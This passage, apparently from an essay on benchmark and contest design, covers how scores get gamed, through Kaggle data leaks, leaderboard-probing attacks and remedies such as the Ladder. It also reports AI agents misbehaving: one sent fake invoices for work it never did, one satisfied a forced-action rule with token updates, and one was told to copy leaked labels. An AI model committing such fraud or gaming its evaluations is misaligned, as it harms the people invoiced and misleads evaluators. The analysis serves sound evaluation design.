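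The order of the top two is also uncertain. Astra's average loss was $113 smaller than Fable's, only about 1.3 times the standard error of the difference, so another five businesses each could easily reverse the order. A single venture selling funeral programmes caused half of Fable's losses, although it also brought in $338 in revenue. And 77 hours is a short time to recover money spent on finding customers.

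A similar trial earlier in the year ended with no revenue. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Almost all of them chose to sleep for most of that time, one for more than 40 hours in a row. More seriously, Qwen 3.8 sent strangers invoices totaling $12,431 for work it had never done. Bottleneck Labs immediately voided the invoices, but if the recipients had paid even 5% of the total, Qwen would have received about $620 and probably finished first. Under a profit score, a failed fraud counts the same as a harmless idea that earns nothing, so an agent that sends fake invoices risks little and may win.

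A daily fee does not solve the problem of inaction by itself, because active agents pay it too and the ranking stays the same. In Vending-Bench, where Andon Labs charges $2 a day, an agent that did nothing would use up its $500 after 250 days, but it would lose because competent agents can make thousands of dollars. Had Andon Labs charged the same fee in Make Me a Million-Bench, every business would have lost about $6 more and Astra would still have won. Charging agents for computing would favour inaction further, since busy agents usually use more of it. In the Bottleneck Labs trial, computing cost about $2,800, nearly eight times what the agents spent on real transactions.

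An agent can easily satisfy rules that force it to act by taking token actions, as the penny bets show. While developing Alpha Arena, Nof1 tried a rule that a model could hold its positions no more than three times in a row. The test model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, complained about the limit in its private reasoning, issued a pointless update to its trading plan, and went back to holding.

Showing what an agent would have earned by doing nothing is more useful. In Alpha Arena, an untouched account of $10,000 would have come third out of seven. In KellyBench and Make Me a Million-Bench, it would have come first, so those rankings mostly compare how much the agents lost. This comparison also gives designers a reason to run the test for longer, or to choose a market in which a skilled agent can make money.

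### What each remedy distorts

Evaluators can discourage reckless gambling by changing how they summarise runs, but each summary favours some other strategy. The table uses the earlier game with a 60% chance of winning and adds an agent that stakes everything once and then stops.

| Strategy | Mean | Median | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bet | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Stake 20% in every round | $1,480 | $1,223 | $1,223 |
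| Stake everything once, then stop | $1,200 | $2,000 | $0 |
| Stake everything in every round | $6,192 | $0 | $0 |

Median scoring, as in the NetHack Challenge, gives no credit for a few exceptional runs, so strategies that rarely pay off become worthless. It also hides disasters that occur in fewer than half the runs. An agent that doubles its money 60% of the time and goes bankrupt 40% of the time has the best median in the table.

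The **geometric mean** of final wealth favours the Kelly bettor, since maximising it is the same as maximising the expected logarithm of final wealth. A single zero makes the whole mean zero, even if a software crash caused it. Evaluators can replace zeros with a small sum, but the result then depends heavily on the sum they choose. If an agent finishes four runs with $10,000 and one with zero, the geometric mean is $1,585 when the zero is counted as $1 and $3,981 when it is counted as $100.

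In KellyBench, Grady and colleagues reward an agent after each day of matches with the change in the logarithm of its wealth, which should teach it to avoid ruin. But six of the 25 runs ended with no money, and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. GLM-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.5 would all tie at minus infinity if their runs were averaged on that scale. The main results table instead ranks the models by ordinary average returns, which is not the measure the environment rewards.

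Evaluators could keep scoring by the mean and subtract a fixed sum for every bankrupt run. In the example, the penalty would have to be about $4,700, almost five times the starting money, before staking 20% beat staking everything in every round. A penalty that large would also discourage sensible ventures. A business idea with a 10% risk of bankruptcy would need to earn an extra $470 on average to make up for it, so many agents would do better by doing nothing.

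Averaging more runs per entrant works well against gambles that lose money on average. If each of the 100 entrants had to play ten times, an entrant taking the gamble that triples its money 5% of the time would need to win at least four times to beat one that kept its stake, and the chance of that is about 0.1%. More runs do not help against the all-in bettor in the 60% game, because they bring its score closer to its true average of $6,192, the highest in the table. The runs also have to be independent. The five KellyBench runs all covered the same football season, so a strategy that happened to suit that season could do well in every one of them.

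If organisers paid every entrant in proportion to its score, a gamble that returned 15 cents per dollar on average would no longer be worth taking, but an all-in bet with a high average return would be. For probability forecasts, payment by quadratic score gives entrants the highest expected payment when they report the probabilities they believe. Organisers often prefer a single large prize, however, because it attracts publicity and is easier to administer.

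Witkowski and colleagues looked for a way to keep the single prize. They proved that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make honesty strictly the best choice. Such a rule produces only finitely many results, while a forecaster can state infinitely many different probabilities, so some false reports must do just as well as the truth. Their solution is a lottery. With n entrants, each starts with a 1/n chance of the prize, and the organiser adjusts it by how far the entrant's score is above or below the others' average:

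chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

If Ben states 90% and Anna honestly states 80%, she has a 50.5% chance of winning the prize by her own estimate. Stating 95% would lower that chance to 49.4%, so she no longer gains by exaggerating.

The lottery often picks the wrong winner. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so with n entrants, no one's chance of winning can exceed 2/n. In a field of 100, even a perfect forecaster would win at most 2% of the time. When there are many separate events, Witkowski and colleagues suggest holding a lottery for each and giving the prize to whoever wins the most. If the events are independent, the best forecaster's chance of taking the prize approaches certainty as the number of events grows, but it can grow slowly. For example, if one of two forecasters scores 0.02 higher on average, that forecaster wins 51% of the lotteries. They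 would take the prize only about 56% of the time over the 63 games of a 64-team knockout tournament, and would need roughly 6,800 games to take it 95% of the time.

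## Kaggle: leaked answers in the data

In some Kaggle contests, entrants have found the answers in the contest's own files or elsewhere on the internet. Knowing the answers is a much safer way to rank highly than gambling on an unusual entry.

### How a contest works

The organiser of a Kaggle contest publishes a training file of examples with their labels (the right answers) and a test file of examples without labels. Entrants build a model from the training file, use it to predict the test labels and upload the predictions, which Kaggle scores against the true labels.

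During the contest, Kaggle calculates these scores on one part of the test set and shows them on the public leaderboard, as Banachewicz and Massaron explain in *The Kaggle Book*. Before the deadline, each entrant picks a few submissions, usually two, for Kaggle to score on the rest of the test set. Kaggle publishes the results as the final ranking, called the private leaderboard. The top few entrants may win money, and others can earn medals and points towards a site-wide ranking, in which the highest title is Grandmaster.

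The private leaderboard exposes entrants who have fitted their models too closely to the public scores, but not a leak that runs through the whole test file, because such a leak raises both the public and private scores.

### How answers get into the files

A data leak is information in a contest's files that reveals the answers and would be absent in real use. Even a row number can be a leak. If a hospital numbers its patients from 1 to 10, with the sick ones first, and then divides them at random between the training and test files, a model can use the row numbers to predict which test patients are sick.

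| Patient number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label in the training file | sick | ? | sick | sick | ? | ? | healthy | healthy | ? | healthy |

Patient 2 must be sick and patient 9 healthy. Patients 5 and 6 fall in the gap between the last known sick patient and the first known healthy one, and an entrant who splits the gap at its midpoint gets both right. With 10,000 patients, half of them in each file, only about two test patients on average would fall in the gap, so an entrant could score almost perfectly without looking at the symptoms.

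In June 2026, a contest on Zindi, a site that focuses on Africa, asked entrants to identify fish ponds. The training file listed 570 rows labelled 0 followed by 393 labelled 1. In *Critical Data Leakage* (2026), an entrant called BigZ showed that the test file was almost certainly sorted too, because the measurements associated with label 1 in the training file tended to rise or fall with the row number in the test file. Predicting a higher probability for each successive row would therefore earn a perfect score on one of the contest's two metrics, and someone already had a perfect score on the leaderboard.

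Other entrants asked the organisers to shuffle the test rows and rescore the submissions. Shuffling alone would probably not have helped, and the organisers would have needed new test rows. Contest sites normally match predictions to rows by identifier, so the perfect submissions would still have scored perfectly. Anyone who had kept the old file could also have recognised the rows by their contents.

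In *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation*, Sculley, Cukierski and colleagues (2025), nearly all of them Kaggle staff, describe many subtler leaks.

| Route | Contest | What gave the answers away |
|---|---|---|
| Row order | TalkingData, detecting fraud | Among events with the same timestamp, positive labels always came after negative ones |
| File metadata | SETI Breakthrough Listen, finding artificial radio signals | The organisers processed the files in order of their labels and did not reset the timestamps |
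| Artificial data | SETI Breakthrough Listen | The code that added fake alien signals used less precise numbers than the background recordings |
| Shuffling | Predict AI Model Runtime | Two groups of data used the same random seed, so the order of one held clues to the other |
| Publication elsewhere | LANL Earthquake Prediction | A research paper included a graph and summary statistics of the test data |

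The training file sometimes also contains near-copies of test items. In medical contests, a doctor's hand-drawn circle around a worrying patch of skin can reveal the diagnosis. Sculley and colleagues stress that careful, competent teams made all these mistakes.

Answers also commonly leak through data recorded after the event being predicted. Banachewicz and Massaron give the example of a fraud contest whose files include details that a bank updates only after it discovers the fraud. A model can use these details to "predict" frauds the bank already knows about, but not to catch new ones.

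Such leaks can persist after the host tries to fix them. In a contest run by the trading firm DRW to predict cryptocurrency prices, the host cancelled every submission because of malpractice and issued new data. An entrant's forum post, *95% Accuracy notebooks in the recent DRW Crypto Market Prediction Kaggle Comptetition*, reports that 260 people then scored above 0.9 on the new data, on a measure where 1 is perfect. The entrant, whose own best model had scored 0.07, suspected that they had again looked at future data. The best score on the leaderboard later dropped to about 0.16, apparently because the organiser had removed the high scorers.

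### A social network with the names removed

In one of the best-documented cases, from Kaggle's first year, Narayanan, Shi and Rubinstein won a contest by identifying people in anonymized data (*Link Prediction by De-anonymization*, 2011).

The organisers had copied part of an online social network and replaced its users' names with random numbers. The test set listed 8,960 pairs of users. Half of the pairs had a genuine link, which the organisers had removed from the data. Entrants had to estimate the probability that each pair had a genuine link.

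It emerged on the contest's forum that the network was Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The team made its own copy of Flickr's network and matched the two copies:

1. **Start with the most popular users.** The 30 users with the most followers were nearly the same in both copies, with 27 in common. By comparing how far these users' followers overlapped, the team identified ten of them by eye.
2. **Work outwards.** A program compared each unidentified user with Flickr users through the contacts it had already identified. If both had five such contacts and four were the same, their similarity was 4/√(5 × 5) = 0.8. At first, the program accepted a match only if the two users shared at least four contacts, had a similarity of at least 0.5 and beat the next-best candidate by at least 0.2.
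3. **Look up the answers.** Once the program knew who both users in a test pair were, it checked whether they had a link on Flickr.

Lookups settled 57% of the test pairs, with 98.7% accuracy. For another 19%, the program had several candidates for at least one of the users, but none of the possible links existed on Flickr, so it predicted no link. The team predicted the remaining 24% with an ordinary machine-learning model trained on answers recovered from the test set.

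The contest measured how often an entry rated a genuine link above a fake one. Narayanan and colleagues scored 0.981, and the runners-up, who relied on ordinary prediction, scored 0.969. Without the lookups, the winners' model would have scored 0.953, less than the runners-up, so the leak probably decided who came first. The winners warn that even 0.953 is too high because the model had trained on part of the test set.

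Once they had a clear lead, the winners told the organisers what they were doing and offered to withdraw. The organisers accepted the method and remarked that it was novel.

### Energy readings that were already online

The organisers of a 2019 contest expected entrants to find some of the answers and planned for it. ASHRAE, a society of heating and cooling engineers, asked entrants to predict the energy use of 1,448 buildings at 16 sites. Entrants received the meter readings for 2016 (Miller, Arjunan and colleagues, 2020, *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition*). Their predictions were scored against the 2017 readings for the public leaderboard and against the 2018 readings for the prizes.

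Some of the sites had already published their readings. The rules allowed entrants to use outside data if they posted it on the contest's forum, free for everyone, before the entry deadline. The organisers left the public sites out of the final score but didn't announce which ones they were. During the contest, entrants found a way to download readings from a site the organisers had believed to be private, so the organisers removed it from the final score too.

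Several winners used these readings and called them "leaked data" in their write-ups. The fourth-place entrant, for instance, used them to decide how much weight to give each of his three models. None of the leaked sites counted towards the final score, so the readings helped only as extra data for training and checking models.

The public leaderboard still included the leaked sites and predicted the final results poorly. The five prize-winning entries had ranked 14th, 12th, 44th, 48th and 23rd on it. Many higher-ranked entrants had probably copied the published readings into their submissions, though some may just have been unlucky on the 2018 data.

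### Answers hidden in the winning code

PetFinder.my, a Malaysian pet adoption site, ran a contest to predict how quickly animals would find a home. It hoped to learn what makes a pet's profile appealing and help shelters write better ones. In April, PetFinder.my (2019) congratulated the "well-deserved winners" among 2,000 teams. The winning team, BestPetting, received $10,000.

Nine months after the contest closed, Benjamin Minixhofer, an Austrian teenager who had finished sixth, was helping PetFinder.my use the winning programs. According to VICE's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal*, he discovered that BestPetting had obtained the test answers, probably by copying them from PetFinder.my's website or from Kaggle. The team had encoded the answers and hidden the decoding steps in layers of functions with generic names such as "process". To avoid a suspiciously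 perfect result, the team had its program use a stolen answer for only one pet in ten.

Minixhofer calculated that the entry would have scored about 0.428 without the stolen answers and come roughly 100th. VICE gives its actual score as 0.912 out of 1, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the account. The contest used quadratic weighted kappa, which falls below 1 roughly in proportion to the total squared error, so correcting one prediction in ten would remove about a tenth of the error and raise the score only to about 0.485. Either the team used far more stolen answers or 0.912 was not its official score. A small gain would have been enough to win if, as seems likely, the leading teams had similar scores.

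Kaggle disqualified the team and permanently banned Pavel Pleskov, a Grandmaster whom it considered the main culprit. His employer, the software company H2O.ai, cut ties with him. Pleskov apologised, said he would return the prize money, and explained that he had wanted Kaggle points, not money.

### Private scores in the browser

In December 2020, entrants discovered a leak in Kaggle's website rather than in a contest's data. When an entrant opened a leaderboard, Kaggle's server sent the browser the entrant's own private score and rank, which the page did not display. Hiroki Yamamoto, a highly ranked Kaggle user, showed others how to find them with the browser's developer tools, according to TechDator (2020).

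An entrant who can see private scores during a contest knows which submissions to pick for the final evaluation. Suppose an entrant has 20 submissions that are equally good on average, with private scores that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.002. If the entrant picks two blindly, the better one will beat the average by about 0.001. If the entrant can see the private scores and picks the best of all 20, it will beat the average by nearly 0.004. In the ASHRAE contest, first and second place were 0.001 apart.

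Massaron, the co-author of *The Kaggle Book*, called the fault a data breach and demanded to know how long it had lasted. Kaggle replied, according to Security Report's *Kaggle fixes vulnerability that disclosed private leaderboard data via API*, that the fault was a vulnerability and not a breach, since entrants could see only their own scores. It admitted that the fault might have existed since 18 November 2019. Kaggle had identified one person it believed had used the fault to gain an advantage, and it expected the results of most past contests to stand.

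That reassurance is hard to evaluate. The server apparently sent the hidden scores to everyone who loaded the page, so Kaggle could hardly tell from its records who had read them. It could have looked for entrants whose final picks were suspiciously good, but a single good pick could have been luck.

### Why Kaggle tolerates some leaks and punishes others

In these cases, the organisers' response depended more on how openly an entrant had acted than on how much the entrant had gained. Leaked answers probably decided the winner of both the 2011 contest and PetFinder's, but Narayanan and colleagues told the organisers before the result was final, while BestPetting concealed what it had done from everyone.

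Kaggle has practical reasons to favour openness about leaks. Once some entrants know about a leak, banning its use mainly handicaps the honest ones, whereas telling everyone lets them all use it and gives the organisers a chance to repair the contest. ASHRAE's rules therefore required entrants to share outside data with all their rivals and banned private sharing of code or data between teams. Under the same rules, the winners of the 2011 contest would have had to post the data they copied from Flickr on the forum.

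Disclosing a leak can anger competitors, because those who have spent weeks on an honest model may have to start again or fall behind entrants who use the leak. Muir (2019), who entered a 2018 contest to predict the value of customers of the bank Santander, sums up one stage of the contest in *Beating The Best* as "Leak! Competitors revolt!"

Disclosing a leak also does not make the score a better measure of the intended skill. If all entrants use the same leak, the contest is fair, but its ranking may mostly show who exploited the leak best. The ASHRAE organisers dealt with both problems by making the leaked data public and excluding it from the final score.

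Narayanan and colleagues warned in 2011 that banning outside data and inspecting the winners' code would not be enough to stop entrants from exploiting leaked answers. An entrant could recover the test answers, train a large model on them and then delete them, leaving none in the code. An inspector would have trouble telling that model from one that had merely overfitted. BestPetting used a much cruder method, which still went unnoticed for nine months.

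Minixhofer proposed that Kaggle publish every winning program. The rules required winners to license their code as open source but not to publish it. Publication would give many more people a chance to notice hidden answers, though it would not expose a model that had been trained on them.

### Whether finding a leak is a skill

Some data scientists defend leak-hunting because their own work requires it. A researcher who overlooks a leak may believe that a useless model works well. Arvind Narayanan, one of the 2011 winners, later surveyed 17 scientific fields with Sayash Kapoor. They found 329 papers whose results did not hold up once leaks were corrected, according to DataEval's *Data Leakage*. Banachewicz and Massaron add that the sponsor of a leaky contest at least learns which details in its data reveal the answers. The 2011 entry also showed the contest's organisers that removing names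 from a social network does not make its users anonymous.

The reply is that a model built on a leak is useless outside the contest. File timestamps won't help anyone recognise a signal from another planet, and a shelter can't look up how long a newly arrived dog will wait for a home. Banachewicz and Massaron also accept that a leak always leads to a solution nobody can reuse.

Both sides are right about different activities. A researcher who finds a leak is supposed to remove it and then see how well the model does, while an entrant can score higher by using it. Organisers who value finding leaks could pay a separate reward for reporting them, so that entrants could profit from a discovery without building a useless model. AI agents face the same incentive in old contests. *Spatial Atlas* (2026) describes an agent whose instructions tell it to check for leaks before it trains a model, and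 to copy the known labels if more than half of the test rows also appear in the training file.

### Hidden test sets and answers from the future

Many Kaggle contests still let entrants download the test file and upload predictions. The European Space Agency ran two such contests in 2025. In *Fake or Real* (2025), entrants decided which of two texts was genuine. The public leaderboard used 45% of the test texts, and each entrant could make three submissions a day and choose two for the final ranking. *Trojan Horse Hunt in Time Series Forecasting for Space Operations* (2025) used 33% of its test items for the public leaderboard and kept back the rest. *Revisiting the Task of Building Damage Assessment by Satellite Imaging* (2026) points out that limits on submissions matter because every score reveals a little about the hidden labels.

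In other contests, entrants submit a program, and Kaggle runs it on test data they never see. Packt's *Snooping on the leaderboard* explains that entrants receive only a few sample rows, which Kaggle replaces with the real test set when they submit. Kaggle can also block the program's internet access. These measures stop entrants from studying the test rows for patterns or labelling them by hand.

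A hidden test file does not stop every leak. In the hospital example, a program could still learn from the training file that patients numbered 5 or below are sick, then apply that rule to the test patients' numbers when it runs. A program can also contain stolen answers, as BestPetting's did. The organisers still have to remove identifiers that reveal the answers and make sure the answers aren't available elsewhere.

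It is safer to use answers that do not exist yet. If the hospital tested the programs on patients who arrived after the deadline, their numbers would start at 11, and the rule based on patient numbers would call all of them healthy. Sculley and colleagues describe several contests that use new data in this way:

- In **CAFA 5**, 1,625 teams predicted what certain proteins do before any laboratory had found out. The organisers scored the predictions months later, using newly published results.
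- In the **Konwinski Prize**, AI models had to fix faults in real software. The organisers froze the entries for three months and tested them on faults that people had reported in the meantime.
- In the **WSDM Cup**, entrants predicted which of two chatbot answers people would prefer, and the organisers scored them on conversations that took place after the deadline.

Financial contests can use the same method. According to HeroX, the trading firm Optiver scored Kaggle entrants' forecasts of share-price swings against market data from the three months after training ended.

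Organisers who can't wait for new events can write new questions. For the AI Mathematical Olympiad, a Kaggle contest for AI models, an international team of mathematicians wrote problems that could not have been in the models' training data. A related contest on another site, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), uses a private test set and runs entries on the organisers' own computers, without internet access. The organisers also limit the number of submissions, require a short technical report and check after the deadline that entrants have followed the rules.

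Language models have made old test sets much less trustworthy. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they had tested contained a lot of information about Kaggle's standard test sets. They recommend treating a test as leaked once anyone has put it online or sent it to a model over the internet.

That rule stops other researchers from repeating the result, because organisers can use a test only once. Sculley and colleagues accept this and would rather have a trustworthy result than a repeatable one. But future data can also make luck more important. Three unusual months on the stock market could favour a poor forecasting model, and Optiver could not rerun those months to check.

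## Kaggle: recovering test labels from the leaderboard

Entrants can infer hidden test labels from the scores Kaggle returns, even when a contest's files contain no leak. In leaderboard probing, an entrant submits predictions to learn about the labels from the score, rather than to predict them accurately.

### What a single score gives away

Kaggle shuffles the public and private parts of the test set together and releases them as one file without labels. Entrants have to predict every row and don't know which rows count towards the public score. *MLE-bench* (2024) found that Kaggle entries sometimes overfit the public leaderboards, meaning that a model fits the quirks of particular examples and does worse on new ones. It therefore grades AI agents against the private leaderboards.

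Keeping part of the test set private protects the final ranking but not the public labels. Suppose the public part has 1,000 rows and the score is the share of correct predictions. An entrant changes one prediction and resubmits. If the score rises by 0.001, the new guess is right, and if it falls by 0.001, the old one was right. If it stays the same, the row belongs to the private part. With 3,000 rows in the file and five submissions a day, checking every row would take 600 days, so a practical attack has to extract several labels from each score.

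### Decoding the log loss

Many contests use the log loss, which charges an entrant −ln(q) for each example, where q is the probability they gave to the correct answer. For a label y that is either 1 or 0, let p be the stated probability of a 1 and L = ln(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. The loss on that example is

loss = ln(1 + e^L) − yL

The entrant chose L, so they can calculate the first term. The second term is L if the label is 1 and zero if it is 0. If the entrant gives three examples log-odds of 1, 2 and 4, the second terms add up to y₁ + 2y₂ + 4y₃, which is a different whole number from 0 to 7 for each combination of labels.

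The reported score is an average over all the public examples, so the entrant gives the others a probability of 0.5, which costs ln 2 whatever their labels are. With 1,000 public examples, the score is

score = (997 × ln 2 + 7.4583 − (y₁ + 2y₂ + 4y₃)) / 1,000

where 7.4583 is the sum of the three first terms.

| Labels of the three examples | Score |
|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0.69853 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.69753 |
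| 0, 1, 0 | 0.69653 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.69553 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.69453 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.69353 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.69253 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.69153 |

A score of 0.69353 can only mean that the labels are 1, 0 and 1. The entrant then moves on to the next three examples.

Larger batches need larger log-odds, because each additional example doubles the largest log-odds required. Contest sites often restrict probabilities to a range such as 10⁻¹⁵ to 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, which limits log-odds to about 34.5. An entrant can fit more examples under that limit by starting from a number smaller than 1, but then the possible scores move closer together until rounding makes them indistinguishable. With 1,000 public examples, this method gives the following batch sizes.

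| Decimal places shown | Labels per submission | Submissions for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 84 |
| 4 | 9 | 112 |
| 3 | 6 | 167 |
| 2 | 2 | 500 |
| 1 | 0 | Not possible |

Removing a decimal place from the score reduces the number of labels an attacker can recover per submission by about three. A larger test set also reduces this number, because each batch then makes up a smaller part of the average. With 100,000 public examples and five decimals, the batch size would again be six.

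### A perfect score without a classifier

Whitehill (2017), in *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle*, tried the attack on a real contest. Intel and MobileODT had asked entrants to sort images of the cervix into three categories that would guide treatment. In the first stage, Kaggle scored each submission on all 512 test images and allowed five submissions a day.

With three categories, a batch of six images has 3⁶ = 729 possible labellings. Whitehill searched at random for a table of guesses that would give each labelling a clearly different loss. He found one for six images but never for seven. After 98 submissions, he had recovered all 512 labels. His loss of 0.00000 put him fourth among 848 contestants, tied on score with several others. He did this without training a classifier or downloading the images.

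The final ranking used a larger test set, of which the 512 images made up about a quarter. Whitehill gave each category a probability of one third for every other image and fell to 225th, which is still a high rank for an entry based on only a quarter of the labels. Its loss would have been about 0.82 (0.75 × ln 3), compared with 1.10 for an entrant who guessed evenly on every image. The stolen labels still helped because the final test set included examples on which Kaggle had already reported scores. Whitehill recommends judging contestants only on examples that the leaderboard has never scored.

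He also simulated the more usual case, in which the leaderboard scores an unknown but fixed part of the test file. An entrant can find out whether a row is in that part by changing the row's prediction and seeing whether the score changes. With 512 of 2,048 test examples scored, the simulated attacker recovered 93.6% of the labels when scores had five decimal places, 59.4% with three and 38.8% with one. Guessing would have got 33.3%. This version needed more than 500 submissions, or over 100 days at five a day.

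### What the AUC reveals

Another common score is the AUC (area under the curve), the share of positive-negative pairs in which the entrant rated the positive example higher. It depends only on the order of the predictions, so the log-odds trick doesn't work.

The AUC can still reveal test labels. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example with four test cases, which an entrant rates 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. If the AUC is 0.75, the first and third cases must be positive and the other two negative, because no other labelling gives that score.

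On larger test sets, an entrant with a very good model can be certain of some labels. Suppose there are 55 positives and 45 negatives, which makes 2,475 positive-negative pairs. An AUC of 0.985 means that about 37 of these pairs are in the wrong order. If any of the seven lowest-rated examples were positive, it would be rated below at least 38 negatives, which is more than 37, so all seven must be negative. By the same reasoning, the 17 highest-rated examples are all positive. The entrant has to know how many positives there are, and learns only the labels that were already easiest to predict.

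Whitehill also had a simulated entrant use the AUC to improve all its predictions at once, by listing every labelling consistent with the score. This helped a little on 16 examples, but the number of consistent labellings grows exponentially with the size of the test set. An attacker with many submissions can more simply rate one example above all the others and leave the rest tied. If the site counts ties as half, the AUC is above 0.5 when that example is positive and below 0.5 when it is negative.

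### Combining lucky guesses

The boosting attack, which Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe, doesn't identify any single label with certainty. It works on plain accuracy and needs no knowledge of the data:

1. Submit k lists of random 0s and 1s.
2. Keep the lists that score better than 50%.
3. For each example, take the majority vote of the kept lists, and submit the result.

Suppose the leaderboard uses 4,000 labels. A random list typically scores within a percentage point of 50%, and the lists that beat 50% average about 50.6%. Each kept list is therefore right about any given public example slightly more often than not. One such vote is nearly worthless, but 500 of them together are right about 61% of the time. In general, with n public labels and k well below n, the final accuracy is roughly

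accuracy ≈ 0.5 + 0.22 × √(k/n)

| Random submissions | Public accuracy | Private accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 54% | 50% |
| 500 | 58% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 61% | 50% |
| 4,000 | 71% | 50% |

The private score doesn't improve. The private labels had no influence on which lists the attacker kept, so those lists are still random guesses on the private rows.

Rounding scores is a poor defence. Blum and Hardt prove that the attack works as long as scores are accurate to within 1/√n, or about 0.016 for 4,000 labels, so rounding to two decimal places doesn't stop it. A limit on daily submissions is more effective, since 1,000 submissions at five a day would take 200 days. An honest entrant can carry out a weaker version of the attack by accident, by trying many variants of a model and averaging those that did well on the public leaderboard.

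### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard that withholds most of its scores. The organiser first picks a step size, such as 0.01, and then treats each entrant's submissions as follows:

1. Calculate the submission's loss on the public labels.
2. If it beats the entrant's previous best by more than the step size, show the new loss, rounded to a multiple of the step size. This becomes the new best.
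3. Otherwise, show the previous best again.

An entrant who submits random lists now learns almost nothing from most of them. Even without a step size, only about seven of 1,000 lists would set a new record, so the entrant has about seven votes to combine instead of 500.

The proof counts the different submissions an entrant could make. Losses lie between 0 and 1, so with a step size of 0.01 the best loss can improve only about 100 times. A short list of when it improved, and to what, contains everything the entrant has learned about the labels. Few such lists are possible, which limits how many different submissions even a cunning entrant could make, and it is unlikely that any of them does far better on the public labels than on new data. With k submissions and n labels, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3). On an ordinary leaderboard, the boosting attack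 can push the error up to the order of √(k/n), which grows much faster with k.

The guarantee is weak for a contest of ordinary size. With 4,000 labels and 1,000 submissions, Blum and Hardt's bound only keeps the best displayed score within about 22 percentage points of its true value, which is twice what the boosting attack gains on an ordinary leaderboard. The Ladder did much better in their simulations. Its error under attack was no larger than luck alone would produce among the same number of random lists, or about 2.6 points for 1,000 lists.

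For practical use, they propose a version that sets its own step size. It accepts a submission only if the improvement is larger than one standard error of the difference between the new entry and the old best. Suppose a contest has 3,600 public labels, and on 4% of them one model is right and the other is wrong. The new model then has to get more than 12 more examples right than the old one. A change truly worth seven examples would pass only a third of the time, while a useless change would pass about 16% of the time. This hurts honest entrants, who often make progress through many small improvements.

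Blum and Hardt applied this version to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. Only a few neighbouring entries in the top ten changed places, and the differences between their scores were too small to be statistically significant. But the entrants had seen full scores while choosing what to submit, so the test can't show how they would have done with less feedback.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, from image recognition to language modelling. Some agents saw full scores, while others learned only whether each model had beaten their previous best. The agents with this one-bit feedback did as well or better. This suggests that the Ladder does little to hinder an agent that tries substantial changes, though it may hinder entrants more at the end of a contest, when they compete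 over tiny differences in score.

The Ladder also has weaknesses. An organiser who runs it separately for each entrant must assume that nobody opens extra accounts. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports a flaw in the Ladder that leads to severe overfitting when the public test set is small. *The Ladder* considers only a single score, but leaderboards for language models often show many.

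### Little overfitting in 120 contests

If repeated submissions revealed many labels in practice, public scores should be noticeably higher than private ones. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil et al., 2019) tested this by comparing the public and private scores of every submission to 120 Kaggle classification contests, each with at least 1,000 submissions.

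They looked most closely at the 34 contests scored by accuracy. In most of them, public and private accuracy differed by less than two percentage points on average, and either was about equally likely to be higher, as expected from chance. The gaps among the top 10% of submissions looked somewhat less like chance, but even in the clearest case among the largest contests, public accuracy overstated private accuracy by only about one point. The 86 contests that used other scores, including log loss and AUC, looked similar, although the published data did not allow the same statistical tests.

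Five accuracy contests had larger gaps. In one, the organisers did not split the test set at random. Three had fewer than 220 examples in the public or private part, and the fifth drew all its test data from only seven people. Roelofs and colleagues treat these contests as outliers rather than evidence of overfitting from repeated submission, partly because the gap shrank among the very best entries. That may be a little generous, since small test sets are also the easiest to probe. The researchers suggest 10,000 test examples as a reasonable minimum.

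The attacks are compatible with this result because an attacker has to craft submissions that would be useless as predictions, whereas ordinary entrants train a model and upload its best guesses. Blum and Hardt suggest that people who respond only to clear improvements are in effect following the Ladder algorithm. An attacker who wants the prize also gains little, because the prize depends on scores on the private labels.

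An average over all submissions would also hide a lone attacker. In a contest with 24,000 submissions, 100 submissions with public scores 40 points too high would raise the average gap by less than 0.2 points. The study therefore shows that probing did not distort most contests, but it does not rule out individual attempts.

Small distortions can still change the order at the top. In Kaggle's 2014 contest to detect signs of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle, Lubos Motl's team led the public leaderboard but came eighth out of nearly 2,000 teams in the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) attributes the drop to overfitting, since the team said it had "played" the leaderboard by adjusting settings semi-automatically. The team clearly also had a strong model to finish that high.

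### When probing helps the final rank

Probing does help the final rank when it reveals a property that the public and private parts share. The best-known case is Quora Question Pairs, a 2017 Kaggle contest to predict whether two questions on Quora had the same meaning. About 37% of the training pairs were duplicates, but the share in the test file was much lower.

Entrants could work out the test share from a single log-loss score. If someone predicts the same probability p for every pair and the true share of duplicates is r, then

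score = −r × ln(p) − (1 − r) × ln(1 − p)

The entrant knows p and the score, so r is the only unknown. A prediction of 37% for every pair would score 0.659 if the test set resembled the training file. The actual score was about 0.55, which means only about 17% of the test pairs were duplicates.

Entrants then lowered all their predictions to match. Moving from a 37% share of duplicates to 17% multiplies the odds of a duplicate by about 0.35, so a prediction of 50% becomes 26%. For an entrant who predicts only the overall share, the correction cuts the loss from 0.55 to 0.46. Kaggle had split the test set at random, so the private part had almost the same share of duplicates and the correction worked there too.

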